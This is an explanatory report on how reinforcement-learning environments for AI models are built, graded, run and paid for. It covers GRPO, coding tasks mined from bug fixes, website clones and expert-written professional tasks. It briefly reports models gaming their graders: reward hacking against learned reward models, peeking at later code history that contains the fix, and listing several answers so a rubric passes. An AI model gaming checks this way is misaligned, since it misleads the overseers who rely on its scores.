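# Reinforcement-learning environments for AI models: how they are built, what they cost and what they buy

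## What is a reinforcement-learning environment, and how does a model learn from it?

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises a task and gets a score. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, a program marks it, and the training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. For the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, the setting might be a folder of computer code, a copy of a travel website or an imitation office with its own email and accounts. AI companies build some environments in-house and buy others from specialised firms, and they have trained models on a widening range of environments since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024.

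### A pivot table and its parts

One example of an environment is a clone of Microsoft Excel. The model gets a raw table of sales and an instruction to build a pivot table (a summary that groups the rows and adds them up) showing revenue by region. Barber and Denain gave this example in January 2026 in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, after questioning 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments.

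The spreadsheet clone is the environment: its files, its functions, and the rules that determine what happens when the model opens a menu or fills a cell. A task is an instruction and a grader, the program that scores the finished workbook. According to Barber and Denain, one spreadsheet clone can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another copy of a code project costs little. A world is a whole simulated company, with documents and applications that many tasks share.

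Practitioners use these words loosely, and academics define them differently. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. For the spreadsheet, that means the set of states the workbook can be in, the actions open to the model, the probability of each next state after each action, a rule for what the model gets to see, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Under this definition, the grader is part of the environment. Partial observability matters for office work because the model sees only the cells it has looked at, so it has to act on its history of what it has seen.

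A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. Companies also measure and price model use in tokens. The model cannot click anything itself, so a harness, the software that connects it to its tools, carries messages between them. The maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source interface for environments, describe this exchange as a short cycle in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). A reset command starts the episode. Each step command then sends one action to the environment and returns what the model can now see, a numerical reward, and a flag for whether the episode is over. The complete run, from instruction to finished workbook, is called a rollout.

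The harness affects the result, so a score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested an older Claude model on spreadsheet tasks. It scored 16.7% on their stricter measure when it worked through a Python library and 32.7% when it worked through VBA, Excel's own scripting language.

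For the pivot table, the grader can be ordinary code. The simplest version compares the workbook with a reference solution and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Another version could give partial credit, such as 0.85 for summarising the right data in the right rows and columns and 0.15 for putting the table in the right place.

Charts are harder to grade because many different charts can be correct. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a set of tests of business spreadsheet work, a program compares cells with a reference file, but a second AI model judges the charts. It uses a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements written by an expert. The model marks each requirement as pass or fail, and the score is the share that the chart meets. People can also grade the work. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the standard for calibrating judging models, but experts are far too slow and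 expensive to grade as many attempts as training needs.

A sound grader also checks the result itself rather than the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports a successful booking, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. When averaged over a test set with one attempt counted per task, it is called pass@1. The pass rate depends on the instructions as well as the software. Turing, a firm that sells training data and environments, built a calendar environment and reported roughly 90% success when the instructions named exact calendar identifiers, but roughly 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

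### The training loop

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the best-known version of the loop in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. OpenAI and other leading developers keep much of their own recipes secret, so GRPO is a guide to the principle and may differ in detail from what they run. It goes like this:

1. The training software draws a batch of tasks.
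2. The current model attempts each task several times. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The grader scores every attempt.
4. The software compares each score with the other scores for the same task. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
5. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse-than-average attempts less so. Then it draws the next batch.

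DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question in that first paper. It trained the model R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million attempts.

The rule for step 4 is short:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries the pivot-table task eight times and passes twice. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are: the average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root is 0.433. Each pass therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two large pushes upward exactly balance the six small ones downward. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

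| Passes out of 8 | Mean score | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, so every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The company pays for the computing, but the model learns nothing from either group. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains, it makes no difference how many of the attempts were wrong.

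Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dealt with this in *DAPO* (2025) by throwing out every all-pass and all-fail group and sampling again until the batch contained only mixed ones. This was the last of several changes they made, and it raised their model's score on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, from 42% to 50%.

More attempts per task also help. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time, but a group of 64 only about 27%. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) also observe that harder tasks need more attempts. Tuning the difficulty of the tasks to the model addresses the same problem and takes less compute.

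Partial credit reduces the problem, since eight imperfect pivot tables may still earn eight different scores. But dividing by the standard deviation lets a small difference in scores affect training as much as a large one when no larger difference separates the attempts. If seven attempts score 0.60 and one scores 0.65, the better one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed. Even the smallest distinctions a grader makes should therefore reflect differences that someone cares about.

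False scores also harm training, because each one shifts the mean for the whole group. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, was training a model to paint watercolours and found that rendering timeouts were scored as zero, as if the model had painted badly. Paniego changed the software to leave those attempts out of the group.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model opened the wrong sheet, went back and then built the table correctly, training reinforces the detour along with the useful steps. The hope is that over many attempts the detour gains less than the useful steps, because it also turns up in failed attempts. DeepSeek's researchers also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gives a more precise signal but needs a grader that can judge unfinished work.

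The method also stops giving credit for a change in a token's probability once it has moved too far in one update. With the common limit of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.01 gets no further credit for rising past 0.012. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers found this too tight for unlikely but promising choices and raised the upper limit to 28%.

### What practice adds to text and worked examples

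Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. The model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Everything after that is called post-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers or worked solutions and the model trains to reproduce them.

Text and worked examples supply the right answer at every token, whereas a rollout of thousands of tokens may yield a single number. But text and worked examples do not respond to the model's own behaviour. A worked solution to the pivot-table task shows one expert's correct route through the menus. It does not show what happens after the model selects the wrong range, which is the situation the model will be in. One of Li and colleagues' three arguments for environments is that, with fixed data, early errors accumulate and the model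 gets no practice at recovering from them.

DeepSeek's researchers also objected to imitation because it limits a model to the level of its human examples. To test this, they trained R1-Zero without worked solutions, using only problems whose answers a program could check. Its average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That is strong evidence that a model can learn a lot from practice alone, at least in mathematics and when it already solves some of the problems. It is weaker evidence against imitation, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek went back to training on a few thousand written examples before starting reinforcement learning. Imitation can also help a model reach the occasional successes that the group rule needs in order to work.

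### Tests, and examples to imitate

Leaving out step 5 turns an environment with a grader into a test. Companies use such tests to compare models and to see whether training has worked. The results mean little if the model has trained on the same tasks. Tests are a small part of the demand. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

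Environments also produce examples for models to imitate. The model attempts the tasks, the grader picks out the successes, and developers use those as worked solutions in the next round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek did this with R1, combining the best attempts with other material into a set of about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Kourabi and Patel report that AI companies keep the records of old training runs and feed them into later models. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an account by the investor Sequoia Capital of an interview with two people from the environment platform Prime Intellect, presents it as a selling point that the same environment can be used for testing, reinforcement learning and making synthetic data.

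Some buyers prefer imitation because it needs only a single good attempt, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts that differ and a grader that can tell them apart. Barber and Denain's interviewees found imitation more practical where good attempts are fairly easy to get but a reliable grader is not, or where the attempts hardly vary. One founder said that AI companies behind the leaders lean towards imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Sellers often don't know whether a customer plans to use an environment for imitation or reinforcement learning.

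### From preference labels to office work

Reinforcement learning on language models began with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. Developers trained a "reward model" to predict these choices, then used it to grade the answers of the model being trained. There was usually no software to operate and no correct answer to check. A model trained this way can find answers that score well with the reward model without being good. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's reasoning training for this reason, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

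Rewards were more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that the model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o, and that performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. These are the developer's own figures, and o1 also spends longer on each answer. Still, Kourabi and Patel say that both models were built from the same base model, which would mean that nearly all of the difference came from post-training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method along with R1, so outsiders could follow it. By December the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review quoted by Willison (2025), was describing training on automatically checkable rewards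 as the year's major new stage in model development.

Environments then spread to office work. In early 2026, Barber and Denain's interviewees named business workflows, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building pivot tables, as a major growth area. Kourabi and Patel saw the same spread into healthcare and financial modelling. Halluminate sells environments for investment banking, private equity and consulting. By August 2026 its website, *RL Environments for Financial Services*, was advertising a test of 88 problems from the process of vetting a company before buying it. Some of the problems take hundreds of steps, and working deal professionals wrote and reviewed every one. Environments have moved a long way from sums with a known answer, though a seller's page can't show that the new tasks improve a model.

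### Why tasks became something to buy

Karpathy wrote in an August 2025 post, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), that pre-training needed internet text, fine-tuning needed conversations written by contract workers, and reinforcement learning needs environments. The internet text already existed, and a company with enough storage could collect it. Kourabi and Patel point out that no equivalent stock of tasks exists, so developers have to build most of them from scratch. Code is a partial exception, because public projects come with recorded bugs, fixes and tests.

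Office work leaves behind many finished documents, but seldom the instruction, the starting state and the means of checking the result. Uniyal and colleagues tried to recover these from two public collections of real workbooks. They removed the finished formulas, charts and pivot tables, and had a language model write instructions for putting them back. This produced 2,977 distinct tasks, of which two thirds were for formulas and only 0.8%, about two dozen, were for pivot tables. A company that wants its model to practise on thousands of pivot-table tasks has to make them or pay someone else to.

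## How are environments and tasks built?

How much work an environment takes to build depends on what already exists. Software can turn old code changes into tasks with little human labour. Developers have to build a copy of a travel website before they can set tasks on it. Experts usually have to produce both the documents and the questions for tasks about a corporate takeover.

### Coding tasks from old bug fixes

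Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where people can report a bug by opening an "issue". A programmer answers with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and may add tests to check that the bug is fixed. Together these make a task, with the issue as the instruction, the code before the fix as the starting state, and the tests as the grader.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the search for such material. They work at Nebius, which sells computing for AI. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python and licensed for reuse. A pull request stayed in only if it met these conditions:

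- Its issue had a description of more than 10 characters, and the project had marked the issue as resolved.
- The project had merged the change into its main version, and the change dealt with a single issue.
- The change added or altered tests, and altered other code too.
- It touched between 1 and 15 files.

That left about 153,400 candidates. The team then had to get the old code running, which is hard because each project depends on particular versions of other software. They grouped candidates by project version so that each group could share an installation. A language model then read the project's setup files and wrote an installation recipe. If the recipe failed, the model got the error log and tried again. In 31% of the projects, this produced a working recipe for at least one task.

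Finally, the team ran the tests from each pull request on the old code and again with the programmer's fix in place. Each test could come out in four ways:

| Old code | With the fix | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The test detects the bug. A valid task needs at least one of these. |
| Passes | Passes | The fix has left this behaviour intact, so the task can stay. |
| Fails | Fails | Even the real fix does not satisfy the test, so the task goes. |
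| Passes | Fails | The fix has broken something, so the task goes. |

The result was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, or one for every 21 pull requests. When a model attempts a task, the same tests grade its work.

The before-and-after rule proves that at least one solution exists, but not that the issue gives enough information to find it or that the tests would accept a different, equally good fix. The team used human labels to train a model to judge both. On the tests, the model agreed with the human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. Buyers of tasks made this way can therefore expect some bad graders.

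The model must also be unable to look up the answer. A project's stored history includes the fix, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that models may cheat by opening later versions of the code. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, *Scale-SWE*, which gives each task commands that remove this later history before the model starts.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, the Nebius group (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) later widened its search to 20 programming languages, starting from 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 8.6 million came with tests, and 806,000 of those had a linked issue. The team then kept only projects likely to yield many tasks, which left 584,000 pull requests. Of those, 41,349 installed properly and had a test that went from failing to passing. The team also dropped tasks with unclear issues and tasks whose tests gave different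 results over three runs, leaving 32,079 tasks, or one for every 920 pull requests.

The team estimates that the model calls for installation cost about $1,900, or 6 cents per finished task. Building and testing took 26,400 hours of machine time, about 50 minutes per finished task. The finished environments take up 26 tebibytes, a little under a gigabyte each.

The team gave each project one installation attempt, and about 20% succeeded. More attempts could raise that share. In a side experiment on 103 tasks, the best setup succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. But the method only covers projects that fit in a single container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. That leaves out many business systems, which depend on several services and databases. The team also did not train a model on the collection, so its size is little guide to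 how much a model would learn from it.

### Planting bugs in working code

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford and Princeton, built the tasks in *SWE-smith* by first getting 128 Python projects running and then adding bugs on purpose. They kept a bug if it made at least one previously passing test fail. The model's task is to repair the code.

They planted bugs in four ways. A language model damaged individual functions, either by inserting an error or by rewriting the function from its description. An ordinary program altered code by rule, for example by deleting a loop or changing an operator. A language model also undid real pull requests. Finally, they combined bugs that had already broken a test.

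| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score of a small model trained on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inserts an error | 56% | 0.38 cents | 5.7% |
| Model rewrites a function | 35% | 3.93 cents | 8.8% |
| Program alters code by rule | 40% | nothing | 8.6% |
| Model undoes a real pull request | 34% | 5.53 cents | 9.2% |
| Program combines earlier bugs | 97% | nothing | not compared |

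For the last column, the researchers collected successful repairs by a stronger model, trained a small model to imitate 507 of them, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug fixes. The scores of 8.6%, 8.8% and 9.2% are effectively equal, because the margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points. Training on bugs made by rule, which cost nothing to produce, improved the small model about as much as training on bugs copied from real changes. Bugs that a model inserted on request helped less, although they were the most numerous kind in the collection. The methods might rank differently with reinforcement learning than with imitation.

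The collection of 50,137 tasks cost $1,360 to build and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is under 3 cents per task, but it includes written bug reports for only 10,000 of them. At an average of 2.54 cents per report, writing reports for the rest would add about $1,000. All the tasks in a project share one environment, so the collection takes up only 295 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that a separate environment for each task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

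AI companies now use both approaches on a larger scale. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), developers at the Chinese company Alibaba mined pull requests and planted bugs in public collections, including SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. The planted bugs alone produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. The developers kept a bug only if it made existing tests fail and undoing it made them pass. They withheld the test files that triggered the bug so that the model had to work from the written description.

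The Chinese company Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments for its GLM-5 model from real issues in thousands of projects. They cover nine languages: Python, Java, Go, C, C++, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP and Ruby. Test results come in a different format for each language, so a language model wrote the code that reads them. Z.ai also added several thousand command-line tasks, some based on web pages about programming. Its total isn't directly comparable with Alibaba's, because one environment may hold a single mined task or hundreds of planted bugs.

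Anyone can mine public projects, and a model may already have been trained on their fixes. A private archive of issues, fixes and tests avoids both problems. Its owner can mine the old changes for tasks, then plant bugs in the same environments to make more. Yang and colleagues got nearly 400 tasks from the average project and 2,277 from one large library, so a single well-tested archive could be valuable. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their private code, though they name no such deal.

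### Copies of websites and applications

A clone has the parts of a product that the tasks will use: its screens, the functions behind the buttons, and realistic data. In Barber and Denain's examples, a clone of Airbnb has listings, prices and filters, and the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A clone of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for finance professionals, needs its interface and enough company data to calculate five years of growth.

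Live websites are poor places for models to practise. Prices change between attempts, bookings are real, and trainers cannot reset the site to the same state each time. Some owners also keep models out, as Amazon has done with most AI agents. Kourabi and Patel report that vendors therefore pay developers, often overseas, to rebuild the screens of services such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. Other vendors have copied workplace software, including Slack, Salesforce and Gmail.

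HUD, a firm that makes tools for building environments, puts each application in a container with two layers. The lower layer is the application itself. The upper one is a tool server, which offers the model a fixed list of commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. Suppose the task is to book a flat in Lisbon:

1. The container starts from a saved state, with the same listings every time and no bookings.
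2. The model receives the current page, either as a screenshot or as a structured list of its text, fields and buttons.
3. The model sends a command, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type.
4. The tool server carries out the command in the application. If the click lands on the "reserve" button, the application adds a booking to its database.
5. The server returns the new page, and the model chooses its next command.
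6. When the model stops, the grader examines the result.

If the task was only to find a price, the grader compares the model's answer with the correct one. For a booking, it can check the database for a reservation with the right flat, dates and number of guests. A more thorough grader also compares the whole database with the saved state, because a model could book the right flat but also book two wrong ones.

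Nearly all the labour goes into building the application, so one clone can support hundreds of tasks. Each new task needs only an instruction, a check on the result and perhaps some different starting data. The easiest way to multiply tasks is to change the city and dates, but a model probably learns less from a hundred similar searches than from a mixture of searches, cancellations and refunds. The mixture should not be random, though. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to be similar to each other and to draw on common skills.

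Developers can also connect clones. Kourabi and Patel describe a software task that joins Slack, a browser and a code editor, so a simulated colleague can message the model halfway through and ask for a different feature. Such tasks are realistic only if the clones work. A researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that many builders have AI generate websites so full of bugs that they are useless for training.

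### Professional worlds

To build a task for professional work, somebody has to create a project and all the paperwork that goes with it. A banking task, for example, needs emails in the inbox and data in the spreadsheet.

A well-documented example is APEX-Agents, a test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It comes from Mercor, a firm that sells training tasks and expert labour to AI companies. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor's experts made the test's 33 worlds. A team wrote a scenario, such as a consultancy planning a wellness company's expansion abroad, then took roles as partners, analysts or the client and worked on the project for 5 to 10 days. They worked in Google Workspace, according to *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026), and their emails, research, spreadsheets and slides became the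 contents of the world.

The average world has 166 files. The model can use 63 commands across nine applications, which include mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and a tool for running code. Web search is off so that later changes to the web can't affect the results.

The experts then wrote 480 tasks, between 8 and 20 for each world. Mercor's training worlds have a similar number of tasks. For one experiment, Mercor (2026) supplied 874 tasks in 50 worlds, about 17 per world. Website clones can have far more, presumably because a professional task has to be a sensible question about a particular project, and an expert has to work out the answer.

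One of the banking worlds concerns the takeover of Kenvue, a consumer-health company. A short task asks for Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio, rounded to two decimal places. The instruction specifies the share price implied by the team's valuation model and the diluted earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts. (Diluted earnings allow for shares that the company may still have to issue.)

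The model first has to find the valuation workbook among the project's files and read off the share price, which is about $17.49. Then it has to find the right accounts, take the earnings per share of $0.54, and divide the share price by that figure. The expert's answer is 32.38, and the rubric's only criterion is that the reply gives this number. A second AI model, the judge, receives the instruction, the reply, the criterion and a log of any changes to the files, but not the steps that led to the reply. The task passes if the judge marks the criterion as met and fails otherwise.

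A model that rounded the share price to the nearest cent before dividing would get 32.39. A strict judge could fairly reject that answer, even though the slip is small, because the general instructions require every model to calculate with unrounded values.

Most rubrics are longer. The average rubric has about four yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. One legal task asks whether a court will grant a motion to transfer a case. The reply must say no and explain that the Court of International Trade has no jurisdiction over the claim. If only the yes-or-no answer counted, a model could pass half the time by guessing. In training, developers can instead give partial credit by using the share of criteria met as the score.

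Mercor had experts who had not written the tasks carry out 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor fault in the instruction, rubric or other details of about one in ten. Mercor also compared the judge with human markers, and the two agreed on 98.5% of 747 criteria. But this check did not establish how the judge would grade newer models. By July 2026, some of these models were giving several answers at once, and they passed when the rubric checked only that the right answer was included.

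*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair. Mercor cut the test to 240 tasks, changed the judge, and had experts audit the tasks three times. Where a task had been ambiguous, Mercor put the missing detail into the world, for instance in an email stating which method the team prefers. The model now has to find that detail, as a new employee would. The best score was 24% on the original test in January and 68.6% on the revised test in September. Models improved a great deal in those months, but the tasks also became clearer, so the difference doesn't measure progress alone.

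Experts no longer write every document themselves. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody describes a legal world for which lawyers wrote the scenario and a detailed outline of the files, and AI models helped fill in the files. Turing's *Agentic Environments*, a page from a competing vendor, describes a similar process in which experts supply realistic scenarios, AI agents multiply them, and an automated critic screens the results before an expert reviews them.

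### Getting the difficulty right

A task that the model always fails, or always passes, gives the group method nothing to learn from. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These two wishes roughly agree. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

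1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts give about a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), and 128 attempts give about 92%.

| Pass rate | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |
| 30% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of attempts a company can afford therefore limits how hard its tasks can be. Foody's rule of thumb is one or two successes in 16 attempts, a pass rate of roughly 6–12%. A company with a small computing budget would do better with tasks in that range than with tasks the model passes only 2% of the time.

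A task with a pass rate of zero may be too hard for now, or it may be impossible because of a missing file or a faulty grader. One founder would accept such a task only if another expert had solved it without seeing the answer. Z.ai used stronger models as a similar check for GLM-5's mathematics and science training, picking problems that its previous model solved rarely or never but that models from OpenAI and Google could solve.

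Interviewees also wanted tasks of varying difficulty. One suggested a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model learns first from the easier tasks, and after some training it begins to solve a few that it had always failed. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the company might drop that task and move on to harder ones.

A task with a 70% pass rate still provides a training signal. With 16 attempts per group, all of them succeed in only about one group in 300, so nearly every group contains both passes and failures. The better reason to retire the task is that the model can gain at most 30 percentage points on it, and the same computing could go to a task with more room for improvement.

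Difficulty also depends on the model. On 300 of the newer Nebius tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% of attempts and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120b in 9%. Task writers therefore need access to the model they are writing for, or a similar one. Mercor's experts ran leading models on their drafts and revised the tasks in response. They can make a task harder by scattering the necessary facts across several files. In coding, Yang and colleagues combined bugs from different parts of a project, and note that a bug report with code to reproduce the fault makes the repair much easier. Vendors have to keep making such changes as models improve, because this year's model may solve a task in 5% of attempts and the next model in 70%.

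### Running hundreds of copies at once

Every attempt needs its own copy of the environment, since one attempt's edits would spoil the files for another. A batch of 16 tasks with 64 attempts per task requires 1,024 copies.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), written with the team behind the open-source training software SkyRL, describes in unusual detail how environments run during training. Each world comes as an image, a single file containing all its documents and applications. For every attempt, a cloud provider starts a fresh sandbox, an isolated computer, from that image. The tool servers run inside the sandbox, while the model runs on separate machines with graphics processors (GPUs). When the model finishes, the grader runs in the sandbox and returns the score, and the software shuts the sandbox down.

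GPU memory limited how many attempts could run at once, because the system has to hold the text of every unfinished attempt in working memory. Attempts ranged from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The team ran 550 at a time with a model of 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but only 300 with a model of 397 billion.

Small faults do more damage at this scale. A file download without a time limit can hang until the attempt runs out of time. Connections kept breaking when one process handled the tool traffic of hundreds of attempts, so the team gave each attempt its own process. Above about 800 simultaneous attempts, the judging model's provider also limits requests. The team advises running the untrained model on the full set of tasks before training, with as many copies as training will use, and fixing nearly every error that the model didn't cause.

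Some sandboxes will still crash. Z.ai records the cause of each failure and removes any attempts that crashes interrupted. If more than half of the attempts in a group are valid, it repeats some of those to replace the ones it removed. Otherwise it discards the whole group.

Long attempts also cause delays, because many GPUs would sit idle if training waited for the slowest attempt in every batch. Z.ai and the SkyRL team avoid this by having one set of GPUs produce attempts continuously while another set updates the model. A slow attempt may then come from an older version of the model, so the software rejects attempts that are too far out of date.

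The largest AI companies need far more copies than Mercor did. Z.ai's system handles over 1,000 attempts at once, and Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments simultaneously. Alibaba built a system called MegaFlow on its cloud service. MegaFlow usually puts the model's harness and the environment side by side to reduce communication between them, then grades the result in a separate container.

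Smaller developers can get much of this machinery free. OpenEnv's standard commands let the same training software work with many environments. Harbor, from the team behind the command-line test Terminal-Bench, standardises each task as a folder with the instruction, settings, a reference solution and a grader. Harbor can run many tasks in parallel on different cloud providers, retry failed operations and pass the results to a training system. Z.ai also used this format for command-line tasks.

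Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public collection of environments. These environments use a lightweight software library instead of Docker, the usual container system. The library is enough for tasks that don't need a complete simulated computer. The company has paid outside developers to contribute, and Barber and Denain found that its requests ranged from textbook questions to AI research tasks.

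Even when the tools are free, training tasks aren't free in every field. The coding collections from Nebius and from Yang and colleagues are open for training. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* is also publicly downloadable, with all 240 tasks in Harbor's format, but its terms allow only testing. Mercor sells the training tasks separately.

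## What do the hired experts do, and what are they paid?

Creating a training task in banking or law mostly takes professionals' time. Someone has to think of a realistic problem, solve it and explain how to recognise a good answer, and someone else has to check the result. Firms advertise pay for this work ranging from under $20 to several hundred dollars an hour.

### One task, from idea to approval

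An expert can spend several hours preparing a task like the question about Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio, even though that question is only two sentences long and its answer is a single number.

The problem should be one that people in the job face. Before its experts wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, Mercor surveyed 227 financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers about how they spend their working time. According to Vidgen and colleagues, core professional work took up 47% of that time, and the rest went on things like meetings, messages and administration. Mercor sorted the core work into 18 categories and gave the results to the task writers.

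The expert then writes the instruction, which must leave only one defensible answer. A banker knows that a price-to-earnings ratio can use either the market price or the price implied by a valuation model, and either basic or diluted earnings, so the Kenvue task specifies which price and which earnings to use. Someone outside finance might not notice the ambiguity.

The expert then runs the draft on current models. Some customers want only tasks that their own model fails, which contractors call "stumpers". Professional knowledge helps less here, because models fail in unexpected places. A model that can answer advanced physics questions may tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can be better at finding the limits of current models than an AI researcher.

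As models improve, their weak spots also become rarer, so a usable task can take more of an expert's time. One linguist used to finish three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 struggled to finish one, because the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language.

The expert also writes a reference answer, or "gold output", in the form the instruction asks for, such as a message or a spreadsheet. On some projects, experts explain every step they took, written as if it were a model's reasoning. Developers can then train models to imitate these explanations.

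Writing the rubric takes both kinds of knowledge. A lawyer knows what a sound answer must contain, while someone used to models can foresee a reply that meets every requirement and is still wrong. Mercor's experts included only essential requirements. Law tasks had 4.6 criteria on average and banking tasks 2.9. Banking tasks had fewer because the answer to many of them is a single figure, which is right only if many intermediate figures are right too. The experts then marked their own reference answers against the rubric. If a reference answer fails, either the answer or the rubric needs correcting.

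A second expert may then solve the task without having seen the answer. This requires knowledge of the field but hardly any knowledge of AI. The experts who did this for 96 of Mercor's tasks took 1.37 hours on average, so the estimate of 1.70 hours for those tasks was about a quarter too high. Vendors often quote such estimates of how long a task would take a professional.

Finally, reviewers check the instruction, answer and rubric, and the author revises them. 256 people with an average of 12.9 years' experience wrote and reviewed APEX-Agents. Few of these stages require technical knowledge of AI. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and being very good at prompting matter more than machine-learning skills.

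### The labour behind a large set of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval is a test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Kourabi and Patel report that the experts who helped create it had an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks include filing a tax return for a fictitious person and making slides for a resort, and many would take a person several hours.

Experts also grade a model's work by comparing it with a human professional's work on the same task and choosing the better one. Each new model therefore needs another round of expert time, whereas a rubric takes a lot of labour only once.

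OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench, has nearly 50,000 criteria, according to Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article in The Verge. In one example, someone asks for help with an unresponsive neighbour. The model gets credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for 16 other points.

Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one rubric, which might have over a dozen criteria. At ten hours for every 12 criteria, 50,000 criteria would take about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a guide to the scale, because the doctors who worked on HealthBench may have been much faster.

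Training can need far more. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours and cost $50 million in wages at $50 an hour. These sources have an interest in making demand look large, and models can now write some rubrics. Still, the scale of the work helps explain why AI companies need intermediaries that can supply thousands of experts at once.

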